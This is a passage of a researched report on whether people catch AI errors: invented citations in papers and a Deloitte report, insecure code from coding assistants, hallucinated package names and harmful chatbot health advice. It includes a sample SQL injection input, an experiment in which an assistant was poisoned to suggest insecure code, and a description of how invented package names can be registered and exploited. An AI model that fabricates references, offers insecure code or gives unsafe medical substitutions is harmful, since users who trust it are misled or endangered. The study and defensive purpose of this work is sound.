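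Smaller scans had the same problem. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which checked papers about teaching computing, confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. ICLR (2026), another large AI conference, screened its submissions with a system that flagged, among others, real papers whose foreign-language titles the submitters had translated into English. The organizers had at least three people check any flagged submission before rejecting it. Chatbots do this screening badly. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2 detected many fakes but also flagged nearly half of the genuine references.

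| Scan | Papers | Share with an invented reference | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 1.1% | Staff checked every flag by hand |
| Xu and colleagues, AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | 56,381 | 1.07% | 71% of the software's flags, removed by hand |
| Topaz's team, biomedical papers, 2023–2026 | 2,471,758 | 0.11% overall, 0.36% in early 2026 | About 9% of those called fabricated |
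| Zhao and colleagues, articles and preprints, 2020–2025 | About 2.5 million | 2 to 23 percentage points more than before chatbots | Subtracted as a baseline |

Topaz's team measured how many of its finds were real, but not how many fakes it missed.

### What authors did not check

*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the aging brain that PNAS published in September 2025 and retracted the following July. Its authors asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers, each identifying a real paper, into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references it produced cannot be found in public databases. The authors admitted that they had not checked them, although they could have found the correct paper for each number with one click. They probably thought of the job as formatting and so had little reason to expect invented references.

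Checking references doesn't always catch the invented ones. In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz said that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary he wrote. He knew that chatbots invent references and checked all of his over several rounds of revision. He still missed one that the chatbot had invented, and the journal's editor caught it. This led him to start the Lancet audit.

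In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Zhao and colleagues found invented references more often in papers by people with few earlier publications, who may not know the literature well enough to notice an unfamiliar title. Solo authors and small teams also had higher rates, perhaps because fewer people read the draft or because solo authors rely more on AI. Zhao and colleagues' scan can't show which explanation is right.

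Among the biomedical articles with a fabricated reference, 91% had only one or two, so the fabrications were not concentrated in a few low-quality papers. This pattern fits an author who took a few suggestions from a chatbot and trusted them along with the other references.

### What reviewers look at

Reviewers generally judge whether a method is sound, whether a result is new and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They trust that the authors have read what they cite. Some references on GPTZero's list are recognizable as fake without a search, which shows how little attention reference lists got. One names its authors as John Doe and Jane Smith, another as "Firstname Lastname", and several have an identifier that ends in a row of X's. Others are much harder to spot. One credits a paper on the Poisson equation to two mathematicians who have written together on the subject but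 never wrote that paper.

Xu and colleagues say a typical paper lists 30 to 50 references. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote about four reviews each for the 2026 conference, so checking every reference would have taken around 170 lookups per person, and nearly all of the references would have been real. If one paper in 90 contains a fake reference, as in GPTZero's scan, someone who reviews four papers a year will get such a paper about every 22 years. At the higher rate in *Phantom References*, it would be about every five years. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of the 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

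According to the program chairs' *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*, reviewers for the 2026 meeting of ACL, a conference on language technology, identified many nonexistent references, and the organizers rejected those papers. A final check with software and human readers still found nonexistent references in more than 100 papers that reviewers had accepted. The chairs did not say how many papers the reviewers had caught, so there is no way to calculate a catch rate from the statement.

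Zhao and colleagues come closer, because they could compare manuscripts before and after a check. They traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references. Review, editing and the authors' own revisions together removed about 15%. This may understate what journals catch, since the comparison leaves out papers that journals rejected for their references. For arXiv, the researchers also had 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had turned away, and they estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references got past moderation. Moderators do not audit reference lists, so they stopped the other 21% mostly by rejecting manuscripts for other faults.

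When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references. Two former medical journal editors, in a commentary quoted by Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), want every such paper retracted. Topaz would retract a paper like the one in his sample where 18 of 30 references were fake, but would only correct a paper with an isolated fake reference that the findings don't depend on. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that citing a fake reference without checking it can amount to misconduct when the citations serve as the data, as they do in a review article. Topaz's team found fabricated references 57% more often in reviews than in other papers.

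Cost is no longer a good excuse for not checking references. *Phantom References* puts the cost of one conference-sized scan at about four cents a paper. At that rate, scanning all 5,290 accepted NeurIPS papers would cost a little over $200, plus the labor of looking up the flagged references.

### Reference errors before chatbots

Bad references are much older than language models. For decades medical authors cited a Dr. O. Uplavici, who never existed. The name comes from the title of an 1887 Czech article, *O úplavici*, which means "On dysentery". *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* attributes the error to writers who copied the reference without opening the article, and adds that a respected index gave the supposed author the title of doctor.

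Uplavici's article was real, though, and a reader who followed the reference would have found it. Most older mistakes were of this kind, such as a wrong page or a misspelled name. A reference invented by a chatbot often cites a work that doesn't exist, yet looks more correct than a careless human reference, with known researchers as authors and a plausible year.

Entirely untraceable references also existed before chatbots, so people must have produced some of those in recent papers. In the data of Xu and colleagues, an average of 0.89% of papers a year had an invalid reference from 2020 to 2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025, though ChatGPT was already available for part of the earlier period. *Testing Our Foundations* found confirmed invented references only in the most recent papers it checked, with three in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.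 Paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, may also account for part of the rise, but Topaz's team could not distinguish the mills' work from honest carelessness.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Consultants' reports are not peer reviewed, and their readers seldom have a reason to look up the references. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare, such as pausing their payments. The final report was dated July 4, 2025, and the department published it that month.

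Deloitte's staff and then the department, its client, had the chance to check the report before it was published. It still went online with nonexistent academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

Christopher Rudge, a welfare researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors. According to Accounting Times, he came across more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues. He knew their work, whereas someone outside the field would have had to look up each item. Paul Karp of the Australian Financial Review raised the matter with the department. Emails that DEWR later released show that a deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, forwarded his inquiry to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day. Another DEWR email shows that the newspaper wrote again on August 27, this time about court cases cited in the report.

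The department replaced the report on October 3, the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. DEWR (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". According to RealKM (2025), which reproduces the newspaper's account, more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes were deleted and the reference list was rewritten. *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors* reports that the new version also disclosed the use of a language model, GPT-4o. Deloitte apologized to the head of the department on October 14 (Deloitte, 2025), and CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded a little over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract.

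A note on the report's DEWR page records another correction on February 3, 2026. The note gives no details of the errors, so they may have had nothing to do with AI. But they were still in the text after Deloitte, the department and a newspaper had all had reason to check it line by line.

Nobody knows how common such reports are, because there is no archive of consultants' work to scan. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported similar errors in a publication by another large firm. Zhao and colleagues expect invented references to be more common in government reports than in science, and less likely to be corrected, but they did not measure this.

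### What the scans miss

A scan counts only the invented references that reached print, not those that authors deleted from their drafts. The recorded-cases formula has the same gap for court filings, but for published papers the rate at which fakes were caught later is at least partly known.

The share of fake references caught before publication depends heavily on how many were in the drafts, which is unknown. As a rough illustration, suppose chatbots invent 20% of the references they supply, which is near the low end of the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite. If one reference in ten in a biomedical draft comes from a chatbot, 2% of the references in drafts are fake. The published rate of 0.27% then means that about 86% of the fakes were gone by publication, nearly all of them presumably caught by authors. If only one reference in 50 comes from a chatbot, 0.4% are fake and the share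 caught falls to about a third. Both cases fit the published scans equally well.

Invented references can also become harder to detect once they are published. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. An invented reference would pass that test if enough authors had copied it, and the number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations has risen steeply since 2024. A careful author who looks up an invented reference there may find an entry and take it as confirmation that the paper exists.

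The scans also miss references to real papers that don't say what the author claims. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the "bigger and more important problem". As with court filings, checking that a source exists does not reveal these problems.

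## Programmers who accepted insecure code

Insecure code is harder to catch than an invented reference, which anyone can expose by looking it up. The code does what the programmer asked for, and its weakness shows only when someone enters input the programmer never thought to try.

Suppose staff at a university want a page where they can type a student's name and see that student's record. A simple program builds the database query by joining pieces of text:

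```
"SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = '" + typed_name + "'"
```

Typing Maria brings up Maria's record, and a tester who tries ten more names will probably get ten correct records. But the database receives one piece of text, with nothing to separate the programmer's part from the visitor's. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` changes the condition to "the name is blank, or 1 equals 1". That is true of every student, so the page shows all the records. Programmers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language of the query. They can prevent it with a prepared statement, which sends the query and the typed name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a name. The safe and unsafe versions are about the same length and give the same results in ordinary use.

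*Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026) includes a longer example, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o to let people upload files to a website. The code works, but a visitor can also use it to overwrite other files or upload a harmful program. Glas and colleagues say that developers often accept code once it produces the expected result, and that less experienced ones may not know to look for anything else. These developers have checked the code, but ordinary tests cover what a program should do and can miss other things it allows, such as overwriting files.

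Most experiments on insecure code don't measure how often programmers caught the assistant's errors, because they compare finished programs written with and without an assistant, and those programs include security holes that the programmers introduced themselves.

### Two experiments with early models

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, up to two hours for short programming problems. They gave 33 people an assistant based on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and the other 14 no AI. Everyone could search the web. The problems included encrypting text, signing a message, opening files from one permitted folder only, adding a student to a database and formatting a number in C.

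On the database problem, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant (36%) wrote code that was open to SQL injection, against one of the 14 without it (7%). On encryption, about half of the assisted group and a fifth of the control group gave an insecure answer. Both differences were statistically significant. People with the assistant were also less likely to give secure answers when signing messages (3% against 22%) and restricting access to files (9% against 29%), but with only 14 people in the control group, chance could explain these gaps. On the C problem, there was no clear difference in security overall between the two groups' answers. On every problem, the assisted group rated its own answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated its own.

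The screen recordings show how participants came to accept insecure answers. One participant asked for a function that would add an entry to the table, received an insecure query built by joining pieces of text, and copied it. Another received insecure code for signing messages, with one line missing. This participant worked out the missing line from the error messages, wrote tests, and submitted the answer when the tests passed.

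Some participants were better at rejecting bad suggestions. Those with security experience copied about 7% of the assistant's outputs on the database problem, compared with about 25% for those without it. Participants had to substantially edit 86% of the secure answers. But only about 1% of prompts to the assistant mentioned security or safety.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) gives the full account of the shopping list experiment, which found a much smaller effect among 58 students. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions. Half used an editor that showed suggestions from code-cushman-001, another OpenAI model of the same generation, and could accept a suggestion or keep typing. Three of the researchers then read all the programs together without knowing which group each came from.

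The researchers concluded that the assisted group's rate of critical bugs was at most 10% higher. The 10% is the largest increase they were willing to accept, not the increase they measured. They chose it themselves, following drug trials that test whether a side effect stays within a tolerable limit.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the assisted group's bugs came from. About 36% were in suggestions that students had accepted, and 63% were in code that students had written themselves. One second-year student accepted a suggested function that turned a shopping list item into a line of text, and submitted it unchanged. The function passed the basic tests, but a long enough item name would run past the end of the memory set aside for it, one of the most dangerous errors in C. The file stated the maximum length near the top, where the student could have seen it.

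Several differences between the experiments could explain their different results. The shopping list assistant offered at most 64 tokens (roughly 250 characters) at a time, while participants in Perry and colleagues' experiment could ask for a complete answer and paste it in. Pasting in a whole answer leaves the main design choices to the model, whereas a programmer who reads short suggestions is still writing the function. On the database problem, the security of the answer depended on one such choice, whether to build the query by joining text or to use a prepared statement.

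The programming language may also have mattered, because both of Sandoval's groups wrote many bugs in C, which could have hidden a difference between the groups. Perry and colleagues also found mixed results on their one C problem. Sandoval writes that the result could reverse for server-side web code, where injection and login bugs dominate. The statistical tests differed too, since Perry and colleagues tested whether the groups differed at all, while Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the difference was below a limit.

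We can learn little about current assistants from these results, because the two models date from 2022 and are far weaker than the ones programmers use now. They also worked differently, by continuing a piece of code or text. Perry and colleagues found that the assistant often answered in JavaScript when people wanted C, a problem few users of modern chatbots will have seen. But the participants' habit of testing only whether the code works does not depend on the model, and it appears again in the later experiments.

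### Storing passwords before and after AI

Password storage allows the best comparison with the years before AI assistants, because researchers set programmers nearly the same task in both periods. If a website stores passwords in readable form, known as plaintext, a thief who copies the database has all of them. A careful programmer has the site run each password through a one-way function, called a hash, and store only the result. When the user logs in, the site hashes the typed password and compares the two results. A good scheme uses a hash function that is slow on purpose, such as bcrypt, and mixes in a random value, called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different results. Users can still log in if the site stores plaintext, so again an ordinary test does not reveal the problem.

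In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), a laboratory study from before AI assistants, 20 computer science students wrote user registration code for a website. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely, and all the others stored them in plaintext. Without this baseline, the same result among students using ChatGPT would have seemed to be caused by the chatbot.

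Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the task with AI tools available. They published in April 2026 but collected their data from 21 students in Germany between August and November 2023 and from 80 freelance developers between February and June 2024. All four groups of participants got the same task. The first got no further instructions, the second was told to use an AI tool, the third was told to store passwords securely, and the fourth was told to do both. Everyone could use any source on the internet.

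Only 8 of the 21 students got their program to store users. None of the five who received just the task did, so the students' results can't show whether AI would have changed the earlier finding. But the researchers' screen recordings show what students did with the AI's suggestions. One student asked ChatGPT about validating passwords and got an answer that recommended bcrypt along with several other changes. The student made all the other changes but left out bcrypt, and this underreliance left the program insecure.

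Another student got a good answer from ChatGPT, with bcrypt and a salt, but had trouble installing the library it required. The student told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible and asked how to hash a password. The new code needed no library but had no salt, and the student used it. Eleven of the 21 students said in interviews that it was important to check an AI's answers, but only two checked each piece of code before using it.

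The 80 freelancers were more experienced, with nearly seven years of Java on average, and 78 of them wrote working programs. The table shows how many in each group of 20 stored passwords in plaintext in their first submission, and how many said they had used AI.

| Instruction | Plaintext in first version | Reported using AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
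| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The instruction about security made a large difference, but the researchers detected no effect from the instruction to use AI. Actually using AI also made little difference. Among the 38 freelancers who wrote a working program without an instruction about security, 17 of the 20 who used AI stored plaintext, as did 15 of the 18 who did not. People who did not think about security did not ask the AI about it.

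Among freelancers who got the security instruction, 2 of the 24 who used AI handed in plaintext, compared with 7 of the 16 who did not. Yardim and colleagues conclude that AI assistants help when the programmer also has a security instruction. That may be true, but the freelancers decided for themselves whether to use AI, so the comparison is not randomized. Six of the seven who stored plaintext without using AI had been told to use it as well as given the security instruction. They ignored both instructions, so they may have read the task carelessly.

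Four of the 13 AI users with both instructions avoided plaintext but used a fast hash without a salt, which scored one or two points out of seven on the researchers' scale. An attacker who steals the database can guess passwords protected this way very quickly. The researchers also asked the 41 people who had handed in plaintext to fix it, and six declined. Several of the six thought the passwords were already protected because they had encoded them in Base64, which anyone can reverse.

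Yardim and colleagues also compare their freelancers with a similar group from before AI assistants. The average score rose from 0.4 to 1.3 out of seven without a security instruction, and from 1.8 to 4.0 with one. They credit AI for the rise. But three of the four freelancers who hashed passwords without a security instruction said they had used no AI, and the researchers recruited the two groups on different websites. Part of the rise must have come from something else, such as better general knowledge of password storage.

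### When a general instruction was not enough

The instruction in the password studies specified exactly what to protect. Developers in two other experiments from 2026 were told only in general terms that security mattered, and most of their programs still had security flaws.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 159 freelancers built a small Python web application where users could register, log in and keep a list of links. A third of the freelancers used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told all of them to pay attention to security. They then checked the 138 working programs for five weaknesses and gave a point for each one the developer had avoided.

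The average score was 1.81 points without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, though the gap between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065). Even the best group avoided fewer than half of the weaknesses on average.

| Weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
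| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor's text can run as code in other visitors' browsers) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another website can send requests in a user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Missing checks on what users enter | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Developers with Gemini made fewer errors with passwords and database queries, where secure code is about as long as insecure code. They did hardly any better on request forgery, where a developer has to add a protection that the application works without. A possible reason is that developers ask for the features in the task description and don't think to ask for a protection it doesn't list. This is a guess, because the researchers couldn't see the conversations. Gemini users estimated that they had adopted about 57% of its suggestions.

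Participants with more years of programming experience tended to produce somewhat more secure code, but experience explained only a small part of the variation. Those who reported experience in security did no better than the rest, and some with the least security knowledge trusted Gemini because they knew so little. One wrote that they did not know enough to tell whether its code was insecure. In an earlier experiment by Asare and others, summarized by Jost and colleagues, 25 students and professionals produced more secure code with the assistant GitHub Copilot on the harder of two problems, but Copilot made no difference on the easier one.

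Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 freelance developers do one task with Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. The researchers randomized the order of the tasks and which one the developers did with Copilot. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission. Both required security software that programmers often use incorrectly. The developers knew the researchers would judge their solutions on security as well as on whether they worked.

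Copilot made it much easier to get the programs working. Everyone finished the connection task, but Copilot users took 14 minutes on average and the others took 26. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. Copilot users took 23 minutes on that task and the others took 62.

None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, none of the developers made the program check that the name on the server's certificate matched the server it was contacting, so an attacker could pose as the server and read the traffic. In the Gmail task, nobody included the random value that protects a user's session against forged requests. The standard was strict, because a single flaw was enough for a program to fail. Because every program failed, the experiment couldn't show whether Copilot changed the chance of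 a fully secure result. The two groups had similar rates of individual flaws. For example, 19 of the 22 developers without Copilot allowed outdated encryption on the connection task, as did 18 of the 22 with it.

Many of the developers did not see that their finished code was insecure. After each task, they rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. In 88 attempts, they said their solution was insecure only 11 times, eight after working alone and three after using Copilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neutral answers did not count as recognizing the problem, so some developers who gave them may have had doubts. Developers also misjudged code they wrote without AI, so Copilot can't be the whole explanation.

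Only seven of the 44 mentioned security to Copilot, and five of those had only pasted in wording from the task. One of the other two, who had already got the Gmail program working, asked Copilot to review it for security. Copilot's recommendations included storing the login credentials in encrypted form, but the developer ended the task without making any changes.

Mousavi and colleagues requested the missing reviews themselves by adding one message to 38 saved conversations, asking Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot fixed outdated encryption in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing check of the server's name in 42%, but on the Gmail task it never mentioned the missing random value. The extra message would have removed some of the security holes, but a developer who assumed the improved code was secure would still have been wrong.

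### How often developers rejected insecure suggestions

The experiments above can't produce a catch rate, because the researchers did not control what the assistant suggested. Two others used planted errors.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 30 professional developers from three companies wrote three short programs, one of which involved two separate security decisions. Ten developers had an assistant that wrote code on request, and ten had no tool. (The other ten had an autocomplete tool, but many of them copied code from the web and never saw its suggestions, so their results don't give a catch rate.) The table gives the share of developers with the assistant who did not use the insecure suggestion, and the share of each group whose finished code was insecure.

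| Decision | Catch rate | Insecure code with the assistant | Insecure code with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 10% | 100% | 44% |
| Encryption method | 20% | 80% | 11% |
| Database query | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Looking up a web address | 30% | 70% | 20% |

Each group had ten people, so one person changes a rate by ten percentage points. The exact figures therefore mean little, but the catch rates were low throughout. One of the three developers who avoided the insecure web address code had not used the assistant for that program. The one developer who rejected the encryption key suggestion made a different mistake. Two of the four cybersecurity professionals in the group accepted every insecure suggestion.

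Nine out of ten developers without an assistant also wrote a database query that was open to injection, as the column for people without a tool shows. So although the catch rate on that task was only 10%, the insecure suggestions did no measurable harm. The catch rate was nearly the same for the choice of encryption method, but there the assistant led eight of ten developers into an error that only one of nine made alone. (One developer without a tool failed to finish the encryption program.)

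Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025, *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*) gave a password storage task to 76 freelancers, some of whom had an assistant that suggested a weak way of storing passwords. Of the developers who were notified that the AI's recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted it, a catch rate of 68%. Many of those who accepted it were confident that the code was secure. The catch rate is higher than those in the table, but the tasks and participants were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the notice alone.

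### Code from real conversations

Researchers chose experimental tasks with many opportunities for security mistakes, and everyday requests may offer fewer. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes an analysis of 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from DevGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by developers. The researchers ran several security scanners over the code, checked the warnings by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, or about 2% of the pieces.

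The 2% rate is far below the one in a well-known test of Copilot by Pearce and others, who found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs. They built their 89 scenarios around the most dangerous known weaknesses, which inflates their rate. The 2% is probably too low, because the scanners could find only weaknesses they recognized, and many of the pieces of code were too short or incomplete to reveal vulnerabilities that depend on the rest of the program.

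The researchers say ChatGPT's code was about as likely to have vulnerabilities as code that developers write. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the research, concluded that ChatGPT's code was more likely to have them, so the comparison is not very firm. The conversations also don't show which code the developers used, so the 2% only measures what ChatGPT offered.

Code in public software projects is better evidence on that point, because somebody has already accepted it. Mousavi and colleagues summarize a study by Fu and others of code that developers generated with Copilot and two similar tools and then put into public projects on GitHub. About 30% of the code samples had security weaknesses. The samples were mostly in Python and JavaScript, so the figure does not contradict the 2% for other languages. But, like the counts of invented references in print, it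 leaves out whatever people deleted before publishing.

Code can also go through later checks, such as a security scan or a colleague's review, which none of the experiments included. These checks are difficult. For *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues rejected the available scanners because they raised too many false alarms and missed too many flaws, and reading 63 short programs by hand took 66 hours. Mousavi and colleagues found that a respected tool for spotting misused security software failed to detect the flaws in their connection task, and that no tool existed for the Gmail task.

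Language models may themselves be turning into a useful later check. In the DevGPT research, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found between 44 and 46 of the 56 confirmed vulnerabilities in September 2025 and repaired between 42 and 44. In October 2024, the rate with GPT-4o was about 50%. But the newer models also raised false alarms. For example, they reported several possible vulnerabilities in a file with a single harmless line that wrote a message to a log. Developers have to judge each warning, which takes security knowledge that many of the developers in these experiments lacked.

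### Invented package names

Programmers build much of their software from packages, pieces of ready-made code that they download by name from public collections. Glas and colleagues note that an AI assistant sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. At first this error is easy to catch, because the download fails with an error message.

The error becomes dangerous when somebody else registers the invented package name. The programmer's computer then installs whatever that person put in the package, and because no error message appears, the programmer has little reason to suspect anything. To catch the mistake, the programmer has to check, before installing the package, who made it, how old it is and whether other projects use it.

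Researchers can test how many people would fall for such a name by registering it themselves with a harmless package and counting the downloads. The count is hard to interpret because automated systems also download packages. Some organizations keep complete copies of the public collections and fetch every new package automatically. Security companies download new packages to scan them for harmful code. Many software teams also have servers that rebuild their program after every change and may download all its packages again each time, so one programmer's mistake can add hundreds of downloads.

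A second harmless package under a meaningless name, which no AI would ever suggest, helps to correct for downloads by automatic systems that copy and scan every package. Suppose the package with the invented name gets 1,000 downloads in a month and the meaningless one gets 700. Automatic systems then account for about 700 of the 1,000, and about 300 come from computers that asked for the invented name in particular. If 250 of those came from one team's server, the number of people who fell for the name could be around 50. Some of them might have guessed the name or copied it from another person's instructions, without any AI.

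Even an exact count of the people who installed the package would not give a catch rate, because it would leave out everyone who got the name from an AI and did not install it.

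## People who followed wrong medical advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom can act on the answer at home without anyone else ever seeing it, whereas other people have a chance to find the mistakes in a filed legal brief or a submitted paper. In such cases, the answer gets a later check only if the person becomes ill enough to see a doctor. Doctors have published a few accounts of such patients.

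### Two case reports

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He had read that table salt, or sodium chloride, is bad for health, but could only find advice about cutting down on sodium. Having studied nutrition in college, he decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride, and he bought the sodium bromide online. He later went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him.

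Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia, hallucinations and poor coordination. The man at first told the hospital that he took no medicines or supplements. His blood test showed a very high chloride level that did not fit his other results, and the doctors worked out with Poison Control that bromide was probably distorting the test. Within a day he began to hallucinate and tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily. As he recovered, he told them about the bromide and ChatGPT. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, while the normal maximum is 7.3. He left the hospital after three weeks and was still well two weeks later.

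The doctors never saw the man's conversation with the chatbot, so its exact answer is unknown. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors thought probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. If the man got a similar answer, it was true for some purposes, and the error was applying it to food. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a later retelling, states that the chatbot suggested the swap, which the doctors could not confirm.

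OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded to the case by pointing to its terms of use. Under those terms, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, users should not treat the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice, so they have to check it themselves.

In the other case, the patient's question and much of the answer are on record. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man in Switzerland who had recently had a catheter ablation, a heart procedure to stop an irregular heartbeat. Afterwards he had an episode of double vision. His heart specialist told him it was a harmless after-effect, and that he should see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it happened again.

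The man's visual disturbance came back. He was not satisfied with the specialist's explanation and already suspected a stroke, but he hoped ChatGPT would offer a less serious explanation and save him a medical visit. He asked, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" ChatGPT 3.5 answered that it was, and listed medication, blood pressure and nerve stimulation as possible causes. He stayed at home after ChatGPT advised him to tell his doctor about any such symptoms and added that in most cases they go away by themselves.

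About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. He had numbness and clumsiness in his left hand, which cleared up within an hour in the stroke unit, and scans found no lasting damage. The doctors diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode that can come before a full stroke. They changed his medication, and he went home two days later without symptoms.

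Saenger and colleagues blame ChatGPT for the delay, but the specialist had already made the same mistake. Doctors also miss strokes when no AI is involved. *Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke* reports delays in 49 of 408 cases at one Japanese hospital. Both the specialist and the chatbot had also rightly told the man to tell his doctor about the symptoms and seek care if they returned, but he acted on the reassuring part of each answer. Afterwards he called the chatbot's answer "valuable, precise and understandable" and the doctors' explanation partly incomprehensible.

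The wording of the man's question also mattered. He had asked ChatGPT only whether visual disturbances are possible after an ablation, and the answer, yes, was correct but did not help him. When Saenger and colleagues told ChatGPT that they had these symptoms after an ablation and asked whether this could be a stroke, the answer was that it could, and that they should not delay getting medical care.

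### What case reports leave out

Case reports, like court records of invented citations, cannot be used to calculate how often people catch errors, because they leave out anyone who read the same answer about bromide and ignored it. They also leave out people whose chatbot correctly told them to go to the hospital and who went in time.

A single case also doesn't show what the person would have done without a chatbot. The man who gave up chloride might have found bromide anyway, since he was already looking for a substitute and could order it online. Eichenberger and colleagues mention other recent bromide poisonings from supplements and sedatives. The stroke patient might have stayed home just because of what his specialist told him.

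News reports and lawsuits add more cases with less medical detail. OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, covers Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old Irishman with a sore throat. ChatGPT told him cancer was unlikely, and months later doctors found late-stage cancer of the esophagus. The entry's text is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* describes a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI. He alleges that, on ChatGPT's advice, he delayed getting care and stayed largely immobile, and then had a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

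### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how people fare with medical chatbots, using scenarios with known right answers and a comparison group. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two short medical scenarios from a set of ten. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain and included details irrelevant to the illness.

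Participants had to imagine they were the patient. They chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering. Naming any one condition on the list counted as correct.

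The researchers assigned people at random to four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's, so people in the baseline group also had the internet to help them.

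Bean and colleagues also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models, to see how well they did without a human user. The last column of the table shows how often each model mentioned a relevant condition when a participant was asking.

| Model | Right course of action, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition mentioned to a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
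| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |
| Average | 56.3% | 94.9% | 68.6% |

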